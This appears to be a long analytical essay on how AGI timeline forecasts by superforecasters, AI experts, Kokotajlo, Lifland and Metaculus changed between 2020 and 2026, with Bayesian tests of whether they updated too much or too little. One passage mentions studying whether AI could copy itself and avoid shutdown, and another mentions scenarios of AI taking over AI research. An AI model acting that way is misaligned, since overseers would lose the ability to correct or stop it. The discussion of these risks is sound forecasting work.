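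## Two groups that moved little, for opposite reasons

Between 2022 and 2024, most published dates for AGI moved earlier by a decade or more, but two kinds of forecaster changed their views little. Superforecasters in a large 2022 tournament expected advanced AI around 2060. A few superforecasters spent two months arguing about AI just after GPT-4's release and ended with almost the same view of AI's dangers as before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who already expected AGI by 2029, moved his median by two years. Judging whether either was right to move so little requires checking what they had predicted for the years in between.

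### A tournament that closed before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other subjects, such as nuclear war and pandemics. For four months they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They stopped on 31 October 2022, thirty days before ChatGPT's launch, so none of their answers were reactions to it. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for distant questions the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

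One question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Another asked for the date of "advanced AI", with a test much like the Metaculus one for general AI, except that the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* takes the place of the model Ferrari. Hadshar gives the median answers:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
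|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 46% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine answered the other, so their answers are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. Discussion also affected the groups differently. Over the tournament, the spread of dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among the AI experts.

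Hadshar considers this test easier than the Metaculus one, so a demanding definition can't explain why the superforecasters' date was twenty years later than the Metaculus median. The institute also put the superforecasters' answers on related questions into Cotra's biological anchors model without changing her compute requirements. This lowered the chance that a developer could afford a transformative training run by 2050 from just under half to about 20%, and moved the median to about 2080. The superforecasters therefore expected slower growth than Cotra did, and measured growth has since been faster than she expected.

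### Sceptics and worried experts in spring 2023

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find out why the two sides disagreed. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

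GPT-4 had come out only weeks earlier. The sceptics' median estimate of that chance went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six members who lowered their estimates credited the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

These are forecasts of danger, so they don't directly measure a change in anyone's AGI date. The two sides hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would come this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed far more about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Ryan Greenblatt objected that this question mixes in other issues,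 such as whether people who defer to trustworthy AI advisers count as displaced, so the 405-year gap isn't purely a disagreement about how powerful AI will be.

The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted demonstrations. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing the disagreement was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average. Progress in many other AI capabilities hardly affected either group's estimate of the risk, but both expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds.

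People with these beliefs can watch a series of impressive launches and leave their forecasts unchanged without contradicting themselves. Whether the beliefs were justified to begin with is a separate question.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

The institute now has answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

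| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. Someone who had trusted the groups equally could use Bayes' rule to update that trust. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or almost 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, which is far too strong. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind every result, so the ratio for a single question is a safer guide.

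Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts in each field, and on green technology the experts missed by more. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median climate expert 0.60 million. Perhaps experts expect more progress from the technology they work on, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that extended current trends.

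Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it more than other groups did. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

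None of this settles who is right about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

### What the 2026 panel adds

The nearest later measurement comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which includes superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be commercially available and beat these professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

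The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this 80% likely before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Those dates are easy to misread, because they leave out the 20% chance that the event doesn't happen this century. Without the assumption, the experts' probability by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). They also gave 2065 as the date with a 75% chance, which becomes 60% (0.8 × 0.75). Their unconditional median therefore falls somewhere in the late 2050s. The superforecasters' unconditional probability by 2047 is also about 40%. (Multiplying one median by another is only a rough method.)

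The closest match to these figures from 2022 is the Bostrom question, since both questions depend on informed people acknowledging AGI, although Bostrom could apply his own standard and the panel had a written one. On that comparison, the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 rose from 21% to at least 40%, an odds ratio of 2.6 or more. The experts went from 46% to 40%. By 2026, superforecasters had roughly reached the experts' 2022 position.

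The change is larger when measured from the survey taken straight after the tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. A rise from 13% to 40% multiplies the odds by more than four, even before adjusting for the earlier deadline of 2047. But replacing all labour includes physical work, which the 2026 definition leaves out, so part of the change comes from the easier target. The 2060 date for "advanced AI" is not a useful baseline, because a system could pass a Turing test and learn a video game without being able to do most professional jobs.

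The panel also repeated a question about AI's importance by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, from a lower starting point. Comparing the same people's answers to the same question avoids the problems of changing definitions and changing respondents.

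Even so, one of their new forecasts had nearly come true before the survey closed. Superforecasters expected that by December the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.5 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Kokotajlo's large revision came in 2020

The AI Futures Project has published several years of median AGI forecasts from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, the Samotsvety co-founder. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the older forecasts are for related events, such as the automation of remote work.

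| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early to mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
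| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The entries for 2018 and early 2020 are reconstructed from Kokotajlo's estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2040, which were 30% and then 40%. In November 2020 he gave even odds that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. This isn't the same event as AGI, but the change is too large for the wording to explain all of it. If the yearly chance was constant, 40% by 2040 implies about 22% by 2030, and a rise from 22% to 50% more than triples the odds. Cotra's odds for 2036 rose by a similar factor over two years. OpenAI published GPT-3 between Kokotajlo's two 2020 statements, though the project's history doesn't include a reason for the change.

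He had therefore already made the kind of revision that most others began only in 2022 and 2023. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's future. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, lists what it got right: text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents; revenue by 2023 would be high enough to pay for training runs costing $100 million or more; and the largest run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that anyone who missed the publication date might take the story for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

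Someone with this view already expected something close to GPT-4 in 2023. Kokotajlo later wrote that things had "gone mostly as I expected" since he joined OpenAI in 2022.

But his two-year move in December 2022 was nearly as large a change in odds as the AI researchers' thirteen-year move, because only about seven years remained to his old median. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a 2029 median in early 2022 implies a 40% chance by mid-2027. Raising that to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5, or by 1.9 after allowing for most of a year without AGI. The project's history links the change to his joining OpenAI. It came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, but he may have been responding to work he could see inside the company.

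He then kept his median at 2027 until early 2025, when it was two and a half years away instead of four and a half. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, his probability of AGI by mid-2027 should have dropped to 31% over that time, so staying at 50% would imply evidence that multiplied the odds by 2.2. If he had put little probability on 2023 and 2024 to begin with, the multiplier would be much closer to 1.

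### Lifland's longer route

Lifland began in 2021 with a median of 2060, borrowed roughly from Holden Karnofsky. He discounted the views of people drawn to AI safety because he thought they were biased towards early dates. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, he saw how badly his own predictions and those of other forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In response, he moved his median to 2050 and raised his probability for 2036 or earlier from a little over 10% to about 20%.

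By January 2024 his median was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suggests that GPT-4 and further thought about Cotra's revision contributed. He then moved to 2035, which he attributes partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". They might have exposed him to better arguments or merely to social pressure, and he doesn't distinguish between the two. In December 2024 he moved to 2032, because an early version of his team's model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI had scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks.

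Lifland's forecast moved by 22 years between 2021 and January 2024, and Kokotajlo's by two. Lifland's moved more mainly because he started with a later forecast.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master certain benchmarks and then added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He suspected that disappointing gains from larger initial training runs had made him receptive to their argument.

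Two months later he and his colleagues published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In a note added in November, they explained that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median was 2031. The team's two models gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he estimated 2030 because the models might be missing something, then added a year to reach AGI.

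Both men's dates moved later over the rest of 2025. Lifland moved his to 2033 after corrections to the models and evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down ("downlift"). Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, and said in November that events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the team's earlier models, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had. Much of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that point. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035.

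In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The April update moved both AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. Based on new data on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates of how long that length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for automating coding, largely because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He now thought AI could automate coding once it completed one-year tasks with 80% success, where he had previously required three-year tasks. At a doubling time of four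 months, that change alone brings automated coding forward by about six months (log₂3 × 4).

Many others moved the same way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* describes forecasts generally shifting earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The medians barely changed in August. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

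Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that it would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 if there were no deliberate slowdown.

They reached these figures in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028. They also discarded every simulated future in their main model that didn't match METR's estimate, and the remaining futures had a median of February 2027. That result needs caution because the model had just failed a test, and because acceleration this strong was so rare in it that the answer comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. When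 they also required the simulations to match an estimate for May 2026, the date moved later.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who forecast late dates often accept that AI will automate its own research, but think the next step will be slow because data from other fields are hard to collect. The report gives them no reason to change their minds about that step. This objection is a good one against the 35% to 65% range, but much weaker against the forecast for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that some people are overreacting, but also that many of the November revisions were corrections that anyone following the companies' own statements could have made months earlier.

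### Telling foresight from a failure to learn

If a superforecaster and Kokotajlo had each moved their dates by two years after GPT-4, a table of revisions would list the same change for both. Readers would need their earlier predictions to tell which of them had foreseen such a model and which had failed to learn from it.

The tournament recorded such predictions as probabilities, and the superforecasters had given less than 10% on average to the AI results that occurred. Results that unexpected called for a substantial revision, unless a forecaster thought benchmarks had little to do with AGI. That view is consistent, but a forecaster who holds it has few ways to discover a mistake before AGI arrives. The superforecasters' higher figures in 2026 suggest that many of them eventually learned from the miss.

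Kokotajlo's record is strong but harder to score. *What 2026 Looks Like* was a story without probabilities, so we can't calculate how likely he thought GPT-4 was. Its political and cultural predictions mostly failed, and Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture will now matter more to how AI develops. The successful technical predictions explain why GPT-4 didn't change Kokotajlo's forecast much, but they don't establish that 2027 was the right median. For most of 2025, he thought 2027 was too early.

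The first deadline for the Bostrom question is 2030. If Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists, the result will favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought AGI unlikely by that date. Reaching 2030 without AGI would count far more heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast.

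## Vivid products, slow updating and hindsight: three explanations tested

Many forecasters changed their AGI dates after ChatGPT, although the research behind it was already months or years old. They may have overreacted to a striking product, or the product may have prompted them to correct forecasts that had been wrong for some time. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a theory of how beliefs should change and evidence of how they usually do.

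### Head and gut

In May 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI Samotsvety's members had read, published an essay about his own reaction to the new language models. He had followed the field closely and expected the models to improve fast, but he still felt a jolt of "oh, actually" when he tried them. The essay is about the probability that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, but its argument applies equally to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because it concerns how people react to things they already expected.

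Carlsmith distinguishes the head, which holds a person's stated beliefs, from the gut, which holds what they expect without thinking about it. A recruit may sincerely say that he expects the trenches to be terrible and still be unprepared for them. In April 2023 researchers published a simulation of 25 AI characters who organised a Valentine's Day party, and Carlsmith felt himself taking more seriously the idea that we live in a simulation. A year earlier he would have said that such programs were very likely to appear, so his gut was reacting to a paper that gave him almost no new information.

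He gives a numerical example of the resulting mistake. Someone thinks it 80% likely that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should therefore be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). But the future model is hard to picture, so they guess that it would raise their estimate only to 20%, and they report 18% today. When the model arrives, they jump to 50%, an increase of 32 points in response to something they thought 80% likely. The same arithmetic applies if we replace GPT-6 with a fluent chatbot and catastrophe with AGI by 2042.

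The jump proves that the person's numbers were inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. Carlsmith mostly trusts the later one, because his future self will have seen more. He allows for exceptions, such as people with a fear of flying, who know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they board but shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Familiarity can also make gut reactions too weak. An AI passing a coding interview seems less momentous when it happens in an ordinary week.

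His own estimate changed before ChatGPT, and no product prompted the change. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the AI was built. When he imagined facing such machines, he realised he would be more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

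### How much change to expect

The expectation rule, that today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, limits how likely forecasters should consider surprises like these. They should give at most a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will ever rise *x*-fold. If a forecaster at 15% thinks it 60% likely that they will one day be at 30%, those cases alone contribute 18% to the average, already more than 15%, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero.

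Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. In 2020 she could consistently have given such a rise a chance of up to 43% (15/35), so the limit doesn't count against her. The limit is much lower for confident sceptics. The superforecasters who gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists should have been at least 90% sure that their probability would never reach 10%.

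The limit applies to the size of a change, but the direction can be quite predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers. Passengers on a boat heading down a river think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, they will see a sign after the first mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. They are 80% sure that they will see no sign, which would raise that chance to 10%.

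AGI forecasts can work in the same way. Suppose that in 2022 the forecaster who gives a 34% chance of AGI by 2042 also thinks it 70% likely that AI progress will stay on trend until 2025. They would raise their forecast to 44% if it does and lower it to 11% if it stalls. They are therefore more likely to move up than down, and a ten-point rise when the trend holds isn't evidence that they were slow to update. A rise to 60% on the same news would be larger than their own earlier reasoning supports.

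Carlsmith thinks that if an earlier estimate was bad, it is best to say "oops" and move straight to a better one, rather than keep the old number for consistency. A large revision after an expected event can therefore be right, even though it reveals an earlier mistake.

### Matthew Barnett's overdue correction

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett, who later helped develop the framework behind Epoch AI's Direct Approach, offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. That December, days after ChatGPT's launch, he explained in *Updating my AI timelines* why he had changed his mind. He had thought that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Using several models, including ChatGPT, persuaded him that this problem was no harder than others they were already overcoming. He attributed the change to "my own prior state of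 ignorance" rather than to major new capabilities in GPT-3.5.

A reader asked what ChatGPT had contributed if it had only revealed what GPT-3 could already do. Barnett replied that he had tried to get dialogue out of GPT-3 but never found good prompts, so its answers were often incoherent or superficial. He learned from ChatGPT that the underlying model was near the top of the range he had thought possible. He said he had updated more on this than on almost any other language model.

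Barnett's reaction was to a vivid product, but the product gave him real information about an older model. Someone who already knew how to prompt GPT-3 had less to learn. Another commenter, whose median was already between 2032 and 2042, became more worried about the dangers after trying ChatGPT and left the date alone. (A third had found that an earlier GPT-3.5 model failed simple puzzles about cause and effect half the time, while ChatGPT handled them well, so the capabilities may have improved a little too.)

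Much of Barnett's revision had nothing to do with the chatbot. He had built a forecasting model whose median for transformative AI was 2037, much earlier than his intuition. He had also ignored an older model of his own that predicted human-level language models by 2030. He now took more seriously the chance that companies would soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He also cut the regulatory delay he expected from 20 years to between 3 and 10, and that change alone could bring his forecast forward by a decade or more.

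He gave 2047 as his new median date for world output growing by more than 30% in a year, or for an event of similar importance. He didn't give his old median, so nobody can calculate an odds ratio.

His weakest reason was that he had seen almost everyone else move their forecasts earlier and thought he should too, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. Their revisions were evidence if they knew something he didn't. But if they had all tried the same chatbot, or were also reacting to each other, he was counting the same evidence several times.

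### A test based on total movement

A forecaster's old reasoning is rarely available, so it helps to have a test that needs only their published probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin supply one for yes-or-no events. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability *p* and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, over any period:

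expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

For a single step from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). The average value of *q* must equal *p*, so the average difference is zero. No uncertainty is left once the answer is known, so a forecast's expected total movement equals its initial *p*(1 − *p*). On average, people who overreact to news or forget what they knew before move their forecasts too much, and people who underreact move them too little.

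Cotra's change from 15% to 35% gives:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lifetime movement, from 15% | 0.15 × 0.85 | 0.1275 |
| Movement used by the revision | (0.35 − 0.15)² | 0.04 |
| Expected further movement, from 35% | 0.35 × 0.65 | 0.2275 |

She used a little under a third of her expected lifetime total of movement in one revision. Her uncertainty also rose, since 35% is closer to an even chance than 15% is. A rational forecaster's uncertainty can rise, because movement and the fall in uncertainty have to be equal only on average, over everything that could have happened. Suppose that in 2020 she had a 20% chance of moving to 35% by 2022 and an 80% chance of slipping to 10%. Her average movement would have been 0.01, and so would her average fall in uncertainty. A perfectly rational forecaster who got the less likely result would have made the same revision she did.

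A single forecaster's series of forecasts can't show that they updated irrationally unless it is extremely erratic. Under Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a rational forecaster who starts at 15% has at most a 5% chance of making changes whose squares add up to more than about 1.95. Reaching that total would take 49 moves of 20 percentage points each. The formula is cautious, and the true threshold is probably lower, but no published AGI forecast comes close to it.

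A single forecaster who updates slowly is even harder to fault. Moving from 15% to 35% in twenty steps of one point each gives a sum of squared changes of only 0.002. A rational person can follow such a path if the news arrives in small pieces, so low movement along one path doesn't show that the forecaster updated too slowly.

The test has two other weaknesses that matter for AGI. It can't judge a single revision that starts at exactly 50%, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are then always equal. Cotra's probability for 2050 went from 50% to 60%, which gives 0.01 for both, and the two would also have matched if she had jumped to 95%. The test also passes someone who ignores a piece of evidence, because their probabilities match those of a rational person who never saw it. A forecaster who overlooked the scaling research until ChatGPT drew attention to it could therefore pass.

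Pooling many forecasts makes the test much more powerful. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by close to the right amount. As a rule of thumb, the pooled movement should add up to at least 3, or 75 revisions the size of Cotra's. AGI forecasters have published too few probabilities to reach that total, and their revisions aren't independent because they share so much evidence.

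### Movement on Metaculus

Metaculus has enough questions to pool. In data collected in March 2023, the community's forecasts on 199 AI questions moved by an average of 0.0219 during the second half of each question's life, while uncertainty fell by 0.0144. The forecasts therefore moved about 50% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Across all 5,335 questions the excess was about 25%, close to what Augenblick and Rabin found among geopolitical forecasters.

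This is only weak evidence that the community overreacts. On most questions the gap was small enough to be due to chance, and the figures mix yes-or-no questions with questions about quantities. Noise also always adds movement, and the community forecast is noisy when few people contribute. On AI questions, forecasts that moved more than they should have tended to be less accurate, but that comparison covered only 33 questions, and surprising news could cause both the extra movement and the lower accuracy.

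*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests for the opposite fault, slow updating, on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the community took in news too slowly, a rise in its forecast one day would usually be followed by another rise. On the average question, a rise tended to be followed by a fall, probably because of noise. The busiest questions showed slight momentum from one day to the next (a correlation of perhaps 0.1), which disappeared over two days. The crowd therefore seems to absorb ordinary news within a couple of days, but a test of such short-term changes can't detect a failure to absorb a decade of compute growth.

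Noise was large on the AGI question itself. The median for general AI stood at June 2036 at one point in July 2022, at July 2043 in September and at 2039 in October. If the yearly chance was constant, the probability of general AI by mid-2036 went from 50% to about 37% and back to about 43%. Movement, the sum of the squared changes, was 0.02, over four times the fall in uncertainty. The main research results of 2022 were out by the end of June, so there was little news to explain a seven-year swing that summer. The swing was as large as the fall in the median between October 2022 and the days after GPT-4's release, so some of that later fall may have been noise too.

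### Weak signals and strong ones

Augenblick and colleagues offer an explanation of why the same people might overreact to one kind of evidence and underreact to another. People often know which way a piece of news points but not how strong it is. They make a rough guess and, because they know it is rough, adjust it towards a moderate strength. As a result, they overestimate the strength of weak news and underestimate that of strong news.

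In the main experiment, 500 participants saw one card drawn from one of two decks. The green deck had more spades than diamonds and the purple deck had the reverse, so a spade was evidence for green. Augenblick and colleagues varied how lopsided the decks were. With nearly balanced decks, where a card was only weak evidence, participants reacted as though it were about twice as informative as it was. Earlier experiments had almost always used strong evidence and found that people react too little.

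The 2023 working paper by Augenblick and colleagues fits a curve to the answers, where the strength of a signal is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

People switch from overreacting to underreacting when the card is right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Applied to the forecaster who stands at 34%, the curve gives:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio as perceived | Correct new forecast | Forecast after misjudging |
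|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 35% | 36% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 5.2 | 84% | 73% |

Two less artificial settings showed the same pattern. Basketball fans who estimated a team's chance of winning during a game overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket means little, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. In sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far away. Within two weeks of expiry, option prices moved about the right amount or too little. AGI forecasts concern events decades away, and most of a day's news is only weakly relevant to them, so these markets suggest that the forecasts will also move more than they should from day to day.

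For someone who followed the research closely, ChatGPT's release was a weak signal, with a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. The experiments predict an overreaction to such a signal of only about a percentage point. Yet Samotsvety, the surveyed researchers and the Metaculus community each roughly doubled their odds. A forecaster who doubled their odds because of a signal with a ratio of 1.05 would be treating it as 14 times stronger than it was, whereas participants in the experiments exaggerated by a factor of about two. Either those forecasters had learned much more than a ratio of 1.05 implies, or something beyond this bias contributed to the shift.

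Repeated exposure could be part of the answer. Ten independent news items with a ratio of 1.05 each should raise the forecaster's probability from 34% to 46%. If they misjudge each item separately, as the participants did, their probability rises to 56%. Months of demonstrations and headlines could have had this effect. Many of the headlines reported the same facts, so even 46% might have been too high.

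ChatGPT was strong evidence to people who had last tried a chatbot in 2019. Judged by the same curve, they would have moved their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough.

Years of steady scaling had the opposite structure. Each new model that landed on the trend was weak evidence, but together they were strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues find in a working paper that people who see several signals pay too little attention to how many there are, which would lead them to undervalue a long, steady record. The theory covers only news that people notice, and graphs in technical papers are easy to miss.

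How much the record should have changed a person's forecast depends on what they already expected. Cotra already expected scaling to work, so its success added little to her forecast. A sceptic might have given scaling a 30% chance of working and AGI by 2036 a 6% chance, believing that nothing else could produce AGI in time. If the record had completely convinced the sceptic that scaling works, their probability of AGI by 2036 should have risen to 20%, which almost quadruples the odds. A sceptic with the same bias as the participants would have stopped at about 16%.

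It also wasn't obvious at the time whether the scaling evidence favored an earlier or later date for AGI. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so some people concluded that the trend must soon break and that an AI winter would follow unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months, so growth could continue for longer. Before that correction, a careful reader could have used the scaling evidence to argue that AGI would come late.

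### What looks obvious afterwards

A forecast that has moved steadily in one direction can look predictable in hindsight. In April 2022 the Metaculus median for AGI moved five years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't been surprised by the news behind the change, suggested that the community was updating slowly and predictably. He asked what date it would give if it had to predict its own forecast three years later. The median did move earlier again, and he counted this as a successful prediction.

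*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, from May 2022, sets stricter conditions for giving forecasters credit. They should record their predictions in advance, make them clear enough that people will agree on what happened, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck. A general expectation that others will eventually agree meets none of these conditions.

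A Metaculus user showed how little such a prediction can mean. The user gave an 80% chance that the median forecast date for general AI would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Someone then checked and found that the median had already made both moves, so anyone who had predicted either one could have claimed to be ahead of the crowd.

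Even a perfect forecast can look too slow in hindsight. If someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, the correct forecast that a zero will come up starts at 65%. If no zero appears, the forecast falls every day until it reaches 0%. Looking back, the decline seems easy to foresee, but each day there was a one in ten chance that the forecast would jump to 100%.

Similarly, the date AGI arrives won't settle what forecasters should have believed on the evidence available in 2022. Forecasts tend to move towards the truth as evidence accumulates, so if AGI arrives in 2030, everyone whose median was 2050 must have moved their median earlier by then, however well they reasoned. If it arrives in 2080, the same people will have moved their medians later, and the revisions of 2022 will look like a mistake.

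Forecasters can also remember their forecasts as worse than they were. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That summer, she decided the forecast had clearly failed. But when she went back to the written forecast to score it, she found the result more ambiguous than she had assumed, as she recounts on Planned Obsolescence.

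### Were the revisions too small?

Later moves in the same direction suggest underreaction only if a forecaster could have predicted their average size as well as their direction. Some published forecasts look predictable in this way. Between 2021 and April 2025, Eli Lifland revised his median for AGI five times, each time to an earlier date. If both directions were equally likely each time, all five revisions would go the same way one time in sixteen. Two quiet years should push a median later, which makes the run slightly more surprising.

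However, Lifland then moved his forecast later twice before moving it earlier. He, Kokotajlo and their colleagues opened their April 2026 update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasts generally lengthened in 2025, which counts against the idea that the next move was always obvious. A rule of always predicting an earlier date than people currently expected would have failed for most of that year.

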